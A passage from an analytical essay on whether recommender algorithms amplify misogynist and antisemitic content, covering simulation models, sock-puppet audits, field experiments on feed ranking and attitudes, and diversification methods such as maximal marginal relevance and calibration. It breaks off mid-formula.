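In earlier audits, bots that clicked on whatever YouTube recommended drifted toward extreme material. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask why real viewers mostly reach such material in other ways if the recommender favours it. To answer this, they simulate 600 users and 600 items on five political topics. Far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. A collaborative-filtering recommender offers each user 20 items at a time, based on the ten users with the most similar histories.

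In one version, users pick from the 20 at random. For a newcomer whose history contains one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% over 20 rounds. In the other version, users tend to pick what they like. Centrists then rarely see far-right or far-left material, and users consume no more of it than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

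This is probably because a random clicker accepts items that most people would skip. Each time, the clicker's history looks more like those of the few people who love such items, so the recommender shows more of them. Skipping the items doesn't have this effect. The effect doesn't depend on the items' politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for any niche interest, such as Japanese carpentry.

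The model is meant as a possible explanation, not a realistic picture of YouTube. The users in the model have fixed tastes, so it cannot show whether recommendations change people's tastes. It also assumes that extreme material is niche, which may not hold for misogyny aimed at boys. Andrew Tate, an influencer who preaches male dominance, had more than 12 billion views on TikTok before his arrest in Romania. If such material appeals to a large share of young men, the model gives no reason to expect a recommender to limit its spread.

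The paradox also applies less well to Daniel's app. On YouTube's website, a viewer chooses from a list and can ignore most of it. On a short-video feed, the next clip starts automatically, so everyone follows the recommendations at least until they swipe. How realistic a test account is there depends on how long it stays on each clip and which clips it likes.

### Test accounts on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram

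In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) looked for material from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups. *Amplifying Antisemitism*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), used accounts posing as British 15-year-olds.

Three tests in 2026 looked for antisemitism on Instagram. Marks (2026) ran one for the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, and describes it in *Algorithmic Escalation*. The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) reports another, by a research group. Harrison Dupré (2026), a reporter for the news site Futurism, then ran her own and describes it in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*.

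| Test | Platform | Accounts | What the testers did | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | TikTok, YouTube Shorts | 10, including 2 controls | Searched by interest; watched and liked every problematic clip | Manosphere clips in 2 to 25 minutes |
| *Amplifying Antisemitism* | TikTok, September 2025 | 10, including 2 controls | Searched by interest; watched relevant clips to the end | Antisemitic conspiracy theories in an hour (male-lifestyle account) |
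| Marks | Instagram, May 2026 | 2 | Followed mainstream wellness or fitness creators; did not like or share problematic clips | Coded antisemitism in the first 45-minute session (wellness account) |
| Nexus Project | Instagram, 2026 | Several, 1 described in detail | Searched "synagogue"; watched suggested videos | Nearly the whole feed antisemitic in under an hour |
| Harrison Dupré | Instagram, November 2026 | 1 | Searched four neutral terms about Judaism; opened hateful posts without liking them | Antisemitic posts in the home feed within 20 minutes |

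Baker and colleagues scrolled through 400 videos on each phone, in eight rounds of 50, with searches between rounds. Some accounts searched for Andrew Tate and similar topics. Others searched for things like football and gaming, though also for "hot girls" and "men's mental health", which border on the manosphere. In the first round, toxic clips averaged 0.5% of what TikTok recommended and 6.5% on YouTube Shorts. By the last round, the averages were about 72% and 74.5%. (The report's headline gives 76% and 78%, which do not match its own table.)

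"Toxic" here covers conspiracy theories, anti-transgender clips and videos about being an "alpha male" as well as misogyny. Clips that the researchers coded as misogynist or anti-feminist made up 8.3% of all recommendations on TikTok and 23.9% on Shorts. In the last round, the feed of the football-and-gaming TikTok account for a 16-year-old was 88% toxic, but most of that was right-wing political material, and misogyny accounted for only 6%.

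The implied baseline is each account's own first round. Because the researchers liked every problematic clip they saw, the rise measures what the apps recommend to an eager viewer, someone closer to Owen than to Daniel. The two control accounts, which engaged with nothing, would have been a useful second baseline, but the averages exclude them.

In the most telling result, YouTube showed manosphere clips, including some of Tate, to both Shorts accounts registered to 18-year-old men within about two minutes, before the researchers had searched for anything. YouTube was not responding to a taste these accounts had shown. The researchers had set up the two accounts identically, but toxic clips made up 6% of one feed and 20% of the other in this first round. With one account of each kind, much of the difference between any two accounts could therefore be luck.

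Another team interviewed young people who engaged with radical material and used the interviews to create accounts representing several types of vulnerable boys, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media algorithms ‘amplifying misogynistic content’*. The researchers then watched more than 1,000 videos that TikTok suggested to these accounts over seven days. The University of Kent's *Social media algorithms amplify misogynistic content to teens* reports a fourfold increase in misogynistic content within five days, again compared with the accounts' starting level.

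For *From memes to misogyny*, by the children's charity Plan International UK, testers created TikTok accounts modelled on 13- to 16-year-olds who liked football, gaming, dance or music. The charity concludes that TikTok steers boys and girls into separate online worlds within minutes. The finding is relevant to stereotyped recommendation as well as to misogyny.

The ISD audit did compare its results with those of its control accounts. After 90 minutes of manual training, a bot scrolled through each account's feed for 15 minutes a day over two weeks, lingering on clips that matched the account's assigned interests. The two control accounts' feeds were mostly culture and lifestyle videos. The account that had searched for terms like "alpha male" got most of the manosphere clips, including some that glorified Elliot Rodger, who carried out the 2014 Isla Vista killings. An account set up to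 follow left-wing causes such as climate protest got antisemitic videos within an hour and a half, without any searches about Israel or Jews. Compared with what it showed an otherwise similar teenager's account, TikTok therefore amplified this material, but only for accounts that had shown certain interests.

Marks took the most care to avoid influencing the recommender. The two accounts engaged only with neutral posts, and over three days 32.2% of the wellness account's recorded videos and 24% of the fitness account's were antisemitic by the group's coding. These percentages probably overstate how much of the feed was antisemitic. The wellness account recorded only 59 videos in two and a quarter hours, whereas Baker and colleagues viewed 400 in two to three hours, so Marks seems to have left most of the videos shown to the account out of the total. The coding is also broad, counting claims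 that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job as coded antisemitism. Recording a video's link may also have registered as interest. ISD's analysts copied links on purpose to prompt TikTok's recommender.

### Meta's replies

The Nexus Project says its new Instagram account followed only Instagram's official account. The first video that appeared after a search for "synagogue" was an AI-generated scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. Instagram then recommended more such material, which filled nearly the whole feed in less than an hour. The group blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to loosen its moderation. It says Instagram then stopped demoting posts that its systems flagged as possibly breaking the rules.

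*Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that the guide contained inaccuracies and misrepresented its standards, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. The claim about prevalence may be true without contradicting the finding, because prevalence is measured across the whole platform. If one user in a thousand has a feed that is 90% hateful and nobody else sees any hateful posts, such posts make up 0.09% of what everyone sees. Prevalence also covers only content that Meta judges to break its rules, and when the Nexus Project reported videos, Instagram replied that they didn't break them.

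Meta had a better objection to Futurism's follow-up test, saying that opening an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". A new account has no other history, so a few searches and taps can dominate its feed, whereas Daniel's years of engaging with football content would dilute their effect on his. Besides searching, Harrison Dupré had also opened hateful posts and scrolled through the accounts behind them.

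Even so, every user begins with a new account, and a twelve-year-old looking up synagogues for a school project may well open a shocking post out of curiosity. The test is good evidence of what can happen to such a user, but it doesn't show how often it happens, and a result from one account could be due to chance.

Such results may not last, either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of TikTok reproduce poorly and that their findings soon go out of date.

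### Different platforms, years, users and baselines

The YouTube studies found little sign that recommendations were drawing new viewers to extreme channels, while the test accounts' feeds filled with hateful content within hours. These findings can both be right because they come from different recommenders and periods. Chen and colleagues studied YouTube's desktop site in 2020, after the company had tried to reduce borderline recommendations. The Instagram tests took place in 2026, after Meta had relaxed its moderation. YouTube itself has more than one recommender. A 2022 audit by the research charity Reset Australia, on which Baker and colleagues modelled theirs, found that Shorts responded more aggressively to viewers' behaviour than the main site did.

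The two kinds of study also cover different people. The browser extension measured how often ordinary adults went from mainstream videos to extreme ones. An audit simulates a user who has already begun to linger on extreme material, or who has related interests, and records what the user is shown next. If 3% of users ever begin to linger on such material, and nearly all of them end up with feeds full of rants, a study of ordinary users will show that the problem is rare, while an audit will show that it is severe. Chen and colleagues' data also did not include teenagers on phones, whom the audits imitate.

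The baselines differ too. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommender's choices with what a committed viewer went on to watch, while most audits compare an account's feed with its own first session. If rants rose from 2% to 20% of Daniel's feed while he would have picked them 25% of the time, an audit would show a tenfold increase, and a counterfactual bot would show the recommender moderating what he watched. To learn which description fits most boys on TikTok, researchers would have to train bots on the histories of real teenagers and label the clips for misogyny instead of partisanship.

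## Whether recommendations strengthen prejudice

Suppose rants made up 2% of Daniel's feed in January and 20% in June. Someone who says the app has radicalised him might mean that his feed has narrowed, with more rants and less of everything else, that his taste has shifted and he now enjoys clips he would once have skipped, or that his attitude to women has hardened, on the app and off it. Reinforcement is a lasting strengthening of the user's own taste or attitude caused by what the recommender showed, so a narrower feed alone doesn't count.

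### What each claim needs as evidence

Researchers can show that a feed has narrowed using only a record of what the app recommended, even to a test account. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) collected 509,336 recommendations and found that the political videos YouTube showed to male-coded accounts were concentrated on fewer issues than those it showed to female-coded accounts. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) looked at videos linked to incels, an online community of men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners. It found that YouTube recommends such videos increasingly often as viewers choose them. However, test accounts have no tastes or opinions, so they can't show whether recommendations change a person's tastes or views of women.

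A log of Daniel's feed wouldn't show that his taste had changed either, because the app may only have started showing him clips he would always have liked. To test for a change, researchers would have to offer him the same twenty clips in January and in June, and compare his choices with those of similar users who had been randomly assigned a different feed.

To show that Daniel's attitude had hardened, researchers would have to measure what he thinks of women, or how he treats them, before and after. They would again need a randomly chosen comparison group, and a further measurement some months later to check that the change had lasted. UCLA Initiative to Study Hate's *How the Israel-Palestine Conflict Has Shaped Islamophobia and Antisemitism* describes an experiment on 360 American adults that measured behaviour, because people may hide their prejudices from surveyors. In a comparable test,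 Daniel might choose among football pundits or among job applicants.

Taste and attitude can also change independently. Daniel might come to enjoy the rants as comedy without thinking any worse of women, or he might grow bored with them after they had convinced him.

### A model of shifting taste

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) worked out what would happen if people came to like what a recommender showed them. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, which represents the user by a list of numbers, *u*, and each item by another list, *x*. The item's score, *s*, is the inner product of the two lists. The logistic function σ turns this score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 0.5 gives 62%.

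The system doesn't always show the item with the highest score. It picks at random, with better odds for higher scores:

*f*(*x*) = exp(*β* × *s* of item *x*) ÷ sum of exp(*β* × *s*) over all items

The number *β* sets how strongly the system favours clips with higher scores. If the app has only two clips, a rant that scores 0.5 and a cookery clip that scores −0.5, it shows the rant 62% of the time when *β* is 0.5 and 88% of the time when *β* is 2.

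The model then makes an assumption about people, which it calls drift:

*r*(*z*) = *K* × *z* × exp(−*z*²)

Here *z* is the item's score, and *K*, about 2.33, keeps the result between −1 and 1. Drift is positive for items with positive scores and negative for items with negative scores. It is strongest at scores of about 0.7 in either direction and fades beyond that, on the theory that people with firm opinions are hard to move. The user's true chance of liking the item is the system's prediction plus a share of the drift:

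true chance = σ(*s*) + *γ* × *α* × *r*(*s*)

The user's sensitivity, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1. The factor *α* is the room left for movement, which is 1 − σ(*s*) for a positive score and σ(*s*) for a negative one.

Suppose the rant scores 0.5 and Daniel's sensitivity is 0.3. The system predicts a 62.2% chance that he will like it. The room left is 0.378 and the drift is 0.907, so his true chance is 0.622 + 0.3 × 0.378 × 0.907 = 0.725, or about 73%. For the cookery clip, his true chance is lower than predicted, at 27% instead of 38%.

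Daniel now likes rants more than the system predicted, so training raises the score. If training raised it all the way to 0.97, which corresponds to the observed 73%, his true chance would already have moved to 80%. Another full correction would take his true chance to 83%, and the prediction would still be too low. In the paper, the system corrects itself in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

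Kalimeris and colleagues ask whether this process ever settles down. A fixed point would be a list *u* that the system has no reason, on average, to change. In the simplest case *u* is a single number, and each update multiplies it by 1 + *c*. Because drift always pushes in the direction of the score, *c* is positive. If *u* is exactly 0, it stays at 0, and the system gives every item a 50% chance. Any other value grows at every step, so the slightest hint of a preference carries the system away from 0 for good. With many features, the multiplier becomes a matrix:

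next *u* = (*I* + sum of *c*ₓ × *x* × *x*ᵀ over all items) × *u*

Here *I* is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged, and every *c*ₓ is positive. If the items' lists together cover every direction *u* could take, the full matrix lengthens any list that isn't all zeros. Zero is therefore the only fixed point, and it is unstable.

The paper also states that when item features are uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero. The proof works only if there are as many features as items, but real platforms have far more items. The mathematics does establish that the user's list as a whole keeps getting longer. In the simulations, average scores still split the items into a group that the user almost certainly likes and a group that the user almost certainly doesn't.

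One simulation is close to Daniel's situation. It had 100,000 invented items, 1% of them "problematic", and users who leaned toward the problematic kind from the start. The system steered these users toward such items more and more over time, even when only 0.1% of the items were problematic. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led users to them. On Daniel's app, clips that tease women without quite demeaning them might do the same.

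These results all depend on drift, which the paper assumes but doesn't measure. The proof shows only that a small tendency to drift would be enough to keep a recommender from settling. If people instead tire a little of whatever they see, Daniel's true chance of liking a rant is slightly below the prediction. Then *c* is negative and, by the same algebra, *u* moves back toward zero as long as the steps are small.

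The results of other models also depend on their starting points. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated users whose opinions change as they watch. Populations that began neutral tended to polarise, while those already polarised did not become more so. Adding viral content reduced polarisation.

### Facebook's test of showing less

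Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose feeds had averaged over 25% "borderline" videos (mild nudity that broke none of Facebook's rules) for a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Another 37,000 kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material, and that group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

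This is evidence that the usual ranking had shown these users more nudity than was good for engagement. It isn't evidence of drift, because nobody measured the users' tastes before and after, and the result fits the model rather badly. If repeated exposure had made people fonder of these videos, removing them should have reduced likes. Likes rose instead, which suggests that people had seen too many of the videos, an effect the model leaves out. The videos also didn't demean anyone in particular, so viewers of rants might react differently.

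### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured attitudes directly. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, the first on gun control and the other three on the minimum wage.

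In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some received balanced recommendations, with two on each side of the issue, while others received three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again right afterwards.

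Slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but barely changed their policy attitudes. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and conservatives with slanted recommendations chose them 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. The only significant shifts in attitudes came in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 toward the conservative end of a scale from 0 to 1.

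The fourth experiment showed people a fixed series of videos, as an autoplay feed would. The videos grew steadily more extreme for some participants and stayed at one level for others. The escalation made no detectable difference.

The survey could detect persuasion, so a lack of sensitivity doesn't fully explain these null results. Moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, at least when the later recommendations were slanted. But the two recommenders differed by only one video in four, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. Both exceptions could apply to someone like Daniel, who has watched rants for half a year.

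### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer test on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, X's default, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and switching it off for people who were used to it.

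The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with users who did not switch. None of the effects of switching off is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
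| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account on X | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Too few participants can't explain the right-hand column, because it draws on 3,759 users and the left-hand column on only 1,206.

The last row suggests a likely explanation. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of them responded by following such accounts. Posts from those accounts would still have appeared in a chronological feed after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues calculated what the chronological feeds of users newly switched to the algorithm would have contained by the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who had used the algorithm for years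 had presumably followed such accounts long before the experiment began.

The asymmetry could also be explained by self-selection, since users who went out of their way to choose the chronological feed may react more strongly to new material. It remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that personality differences could still contribute.

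If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, some well-known null results are weaker evidence that algorithms have little influence than many people thought. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Because the algorithms had already been in use for years, the experiment tested whether their effects wear off after they are removed, and they might not.

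Suppose Daniel's app suggested five accounts that post rants and he followed all of them. If researchers then gave him a chronological feed and his views of women stayed the same, the rants might never have affected him. He might also still be seeing rants from those five accounts, or have already made up his mind. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these possibilities, so its null result wouldn't establish whether the recommendations had affected his views.

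That point doesn't explain every null result. In another of the Meta experiments, summarised in *Opinion dynamics* (2025), researchers reduced how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources, but polarised and extremist attitudes did not soften. Following like-minded accounts would have shielded users less from this change, because the researchers demoted those sources directly. Opinions that were already fixed could still explain the result.

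In the X study, neither switch changed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Prejudice is more like a feeling about a group of people than a view on inflation or Ukraine, so by this measure the algorithm did not change the attitude that most resembles prejudice. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings may be too rigid to change in seven weeks.

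### Moving hostile posts up and down

Another experiment on X did change users' attitudes in ten days. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

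After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

| | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth toward the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees |
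| More hostile posts | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees |

Both changes in warmth are statistically significant, but only barely; the plausible range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The researchers say the changes are equivalent in size to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Most participants noticed no effect on their feeds, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

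This experiment comes closest to Daniel's case, because it varied how much contempt for a group participants saw and then measured their feelings about that group. The added posts matched the participant's own politics, much as the rants match Owen's views. The experiment supports the claim that a ranking can change attitudes toward an out-group, at least for a while. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through more hostile feeds, but those effects no longer appeared in the final survey.

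In a longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used five alternative rankings to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of thousands of Americans for six months. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy toward out-groups. Effects on warmth can apparently persist while the feed stays altered, but the shift after six months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The comparison is rough, because the rankings differed and the browser extension used to alter the feeds didn't work on phones, but it doesn't support the idea that small changes in feeling add up month after month.

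### Sexism and racism as outcomes

These experiments measured opinions on policy and feelings about political parties, not whether recommendations make people more sexist or racist. It is a guess that contempt for women or for a racial minority would respond in the same way. The effect might be weaker if people absorb such attitudes in childhood, or stronger in teenagers who are still forming their views, but all the experiments on American feeds used adults.

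Some research comes closer. *Opinion dynamics* describes a 2017 experiment by Munger in which bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets, and replies from bots with certain profiles reduced the racism. Researchers can therefore measure online racism as an outcome, but this experiment tested replies rather than recommendations. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, mentions work by Müller and Schwarz in which falls in social media use led to fewer hate crimes against immigrants. Hate crimes are a more serious outcome than survey answers, but people who leave social media also lose their friends' posts and group chats, so the result doesn't isolate the recommender's effect.

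Kalra's experiment isolated the effect of personalised recommendations by replacing them with randomly drawn posts for about 2 million users of a TikTok-like app in India, beginning in February 2023. Kalra was mainly interested in posts attacking India's Muslim minority, though the software that labelled posts as "toxic" also picked up other abuse. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer.

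A later survey of 8,387 users included an index of support for affirmative action and redistribution that would benefit out-groups. The two groups' answers were indistinguishable, and the survey was precise enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. Of these results, this is the closest to a measure of prejudice, but it is still a poor one, because someone can oppose affirmative action without disliking Muslims, or dislike them and not tell a surveyor. The study was also a switching-off test, so it has the same weakness as the Meta studies.

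The random feed had the opposite effect on users who had previously seen very little toxic material. It showed them more of it, about 13 posts a month instead of 10, but they did not share more toxic posts. This counts against the idea that exposure alone creates a taste for abuse, though three extra posts a month is very little compared with a feed in which one post in five is a rant.

The gap in the evidence has an ethical cause as well as a practical one. Liu and colleagues considered subjects such as white nationalism but chose gun control and the minimum wage, because deliberately showing people extremist videos could harm them. A platform could avoid this problem by demoting misogynist clips for a random half of its new users and leaving the feed unchanged for the rest, so that nobody saw more such clips than usual. It could measure users' hostile sexism when they joined, after six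 months, and again some time after the demotion ended. Because new users follow nobody yet, existing follows could not hide an effect.

Hostile sexism is linked to later viewing of extremist YouTube channels, but this link doesn't show whether the viewing then strengthened the sexism.

### An aim and an effect

A recommender can strengthen users' prejudices without aiming to. People who defend recommenders often answer this charge by saying that the system only tries to predict what users will engage with, but that describes its aim, not its effect on users. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, the recommender only corrects its predictions, and no term in its formulas rewards it for changing users. It still changes them if their preferences drift in response to its recommendations.

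The reverse mistake is to infer the aim from the effect. If a study proved that Daniel's app had hardened his attitude to women, that would not mean anyone at the company wanted it to, though they might still be to blame for failing to foresee it.

A platform that seeks engagement may still profit from reinforcing users' opinions, even if nobody designed it to do so. Davidson and Ye describe an earlier model, by Rossi and colleagues, in which recommendations made a user's opinions more extreme and more extreme opinions raised engagement. The opposite can also happen, as in Facebook's test with borderline nudity, where engagement rose when people saw less of what the system had been showing them.

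A recommendation system can also satisfy a preference while strengthening it. Each rant the app shows Daniel might be what he feels like watching at that moment, while fifty in a row change what he will feel like watching next month. The app would then be accurately serving a taste it had helped to create, and his clicks would do little to justify the feed that produced them. The same doubt applies to Owen, who says on reflection that he agrees with the rants. His approval carries less weight if years of recommendations led him to it, and without a record of what he thought before he joined, even Owen may not know whether they did.

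## What diversifying a feed means

A common proposal for feeds like Daniel's is to diversify them, which means making their items differ more from one another in some specified respect. Whether the rants become rarer depends on which respect the platform picks.

If the recommender diversifies Daniel's feed by topic, he may get rants about female drivers, bosses and referees instead of only rants about dating. If it diversifies by source, the rants may come from ten accounts instead of two. Diversifying by viewpoint would reduce the rants' share of the feed by adding clips that disagree with them. Diversifying by social group would put more women in the feed, which would help the women pundits he skips, but a clip in which a man humiliates a woman would also count as including a woman.

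People who build recommenders don't agree on what diversity means. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed twelve staff at a public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands, and asked each to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Their criteria included topic, language, length, the author's background and the people portrayed. One of the broadcaster's staff said that colleagues confused giving different users different recommendations with giving each user several perspectives on a topic. The researchers point out that choosing some criteria means neglecting others, so a list can be varied by one criterion and uniform by another.

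It also matters when diversity is measured. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners who followed recommendations to differing degrees. At the end of the simulation, those who followed recommendations more could appear to have more varied consumption. Yet at any fixed degree of reliance, each person's variety shrank over time. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly warn against one-time corrections, because the feedback loop continues and can bring back the imbalance.

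### Maximal marginal relevance

One widely used method for varying a list comes from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to spare people from reading near-copies of the same text. Their method, maximal marginal relevance, fills a list one place at a time. For each place it picks the item *i* with the highest value of

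*λ* × relevance(*i*) − (1 − *λ*) × max similarity(*i*, *j*)

Here *j* runs over the items already in the list, and only the one most similar to the candidate lowers its score. The setting *λ* ranges from 0, where the method ignores relevance and makes the list as varied as it can, to 1, where it ranks by relevance alone.

Suppose Daniel's app has four clips to rank, measures similarity by topic and format, and weights relevance and similarity equally (*λ* = 0.5). Rant A has a relevance of 0.90. Rant B has a relevance of 0.85 and is nearly the same clip, with a similarity of 0.9 to A. Clip C, a sexist joke about football, has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.2 to either rant. Clip D, which shows women playing football, has a relevance of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.3 to A and 0.6 to C.

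| Clip | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|
| B, rant | 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025 | 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025 |
| C, sexist football joke | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | (already chosen) |
| D, women's football | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 |

Rant A goes first because it is the most relevant. The joke comes second and rant B third, so the top three items in the "diverse" feed are all sexist. The women's football clip misses third place because the joke has already covered football.

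Lowering *λ* to get more variety helps only a little. Below about 0.46, the women's football clip replaces rant B in third place. But the joke stays second however low *λ* goes, because it is more relevant than the women's football clip and less like rant A.

Changing the measure of similarity has a larger effect. Suppose two clips have a similarity of 1 if both demean women or neither does, and 0 otherwise. At equal weights, the women's football clip now moves up to second place, with a score of 0.25 against −0.075 for rant B and −0.15 for the joke. Rant B still comes third. Once the list contains one clip of each kind, every remaining clip has a similarity of 1 to something in it and loses the same amount, so the rest are ranked by relevance. The method gives Daniel one early clip that doesn't demean women but sets no limit on the rants after it.

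Engineers can use other measures of similarity in the same formula. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) compares how articles frame the same topic in order to favour those with different viewpoints.

### Calibration

Calibration means showing each kind of content in the same proportion as the user has chosen it in the past. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. With no other information, always predicting romance will be right 70% of the time, while predicting the two genres in a 70:30 mix will be right only 58% of the time. A recommender built for accuracy therefore tends to fill the list with the user's main interest and crowd out the others.

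To correct this, Steck measures how far the feed's mix, *q*, is from the mix in the user's history, *p*:

*C*(*p*, *q*) = sum over all kinds *g* of *p*(*g*) × log(*p*(*g*) ÷ *q*(*g*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two mixes match and grows as they move apart. (Steck blends 1% of *p* into *q* to avoid dividing by zero.) The system then looks for the list with the highest value of

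(1 − *λ*) × total predicted score − *λ* × *C*(*p*, *q*)

In this formula a higher *λ* means stricter calibration.

Misogynist clips make up 10% of Daniel's past viewing and 20% of his feed, a divergence of 0.036. Strict calibration would cut them to 10% of the feed and keep them there, so the app would stop amplifying his taste but continue to serve it. Removing every such clip would raise the divergence to 0.37, ten times its current level. Steck wanted a measure that rises sharply when a minor interest goes missing, and the formula penalizes the loss of an interest in misogyny as heavily as the loss of one in westerns.

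Calibration could also increase the number of rants. Another user might have Daniel's history but a feed with only 2% misogynist rants, because football clips have taken their place. Calibrating that feed would raise their share fivefold, to 10%. Daniel's own 10% isn't entirely stable either. If he finishes nine in ten rants but only half of everything else, a feed with 10% rants produces a record of finished clips that is 17% rants. A system that counts finished clips as his history would gradually raise its target.

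Steck acknowledges that calibrated recommendations may keep users in a filter bubble, and suggests blending the target with a broader mix, *p*₀:

new target = *β* × *p*₀ + (1 − *β*) × *p*

The broader mix could be the average user's history or an equal share for every kind of content. Suppose *β* is 0.2 and the average user's viewing is 2% misogynist. Using the average user's history lowers Daniel's target from 10% to 8.4%. With equal shares for ten kinds of content, one of them misogynist, his target stays at 10%, and someone who has never watched misogynist content gets a target of 2%.

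Strict calibration also reduces accuracy. In Steck's test on film ratings, the top ten recommendations included 20.9% of the films held back for testing when uncalibrated, but 9.0% under strict calibration (*λ* = 0.99). Mild calibration (*λ* = 0.2) reduced the divergence by almost a third with no loss of accuracy. There is little evidence from social feeds. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers for a survey also titled *Calibrated Recommendations* and found that nearly all used film data and only one reported a field test. They note that calibration can make recommendations less varied for someone with a single interest, and that on a recruitment site it might reduce or maintain an existing bias.

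### Diversity with a democratic purpose

Some researchers who study news start by asking what variety is for, an approach called normative diversity. Natali Helberger, of the University of Amsterdam, set out four answers based on theories of democracy. On the liberal view, people know best what they need, so a recommender should follow their preferences. On the participatory view, it should represent society's main opinions proportionally. On the deliberative view, it should give competing opinions equal room and favour a rational tone. On the critical view, it should give prominence to marginalised people, including when they are angry.

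In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues turned these views into measures. One of them, Representation, applies the divergence formula to opinions, and its target depends on the theory. Suppose 80% of the app's clips about women commentating on men's football are in favour and 20% are against. The participatory target is 80:20 and the deliberative target is 50:50. The critical target inverts the distribution, giving 20:80.

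If Daniel sees only clips against women commentators, any of these targets would improve his feed. But a viewer whose feed matched the app's overall mix would see the share of hostile clips rise from 20% to 50% under the deliberative target and to 80% under the critical one. The critical view is meant to help marginalised people, but uncommon opinions don't always come from them. A platform would also have to decide whether contempt for women counts as an opinion that deserves a share of the feed.

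A separate measure, Alternative Voices, looks at who appears:

(*q*⁺ ÷ *p*⁺) ÷ (*q*⁻ ÷ *p*⁻)

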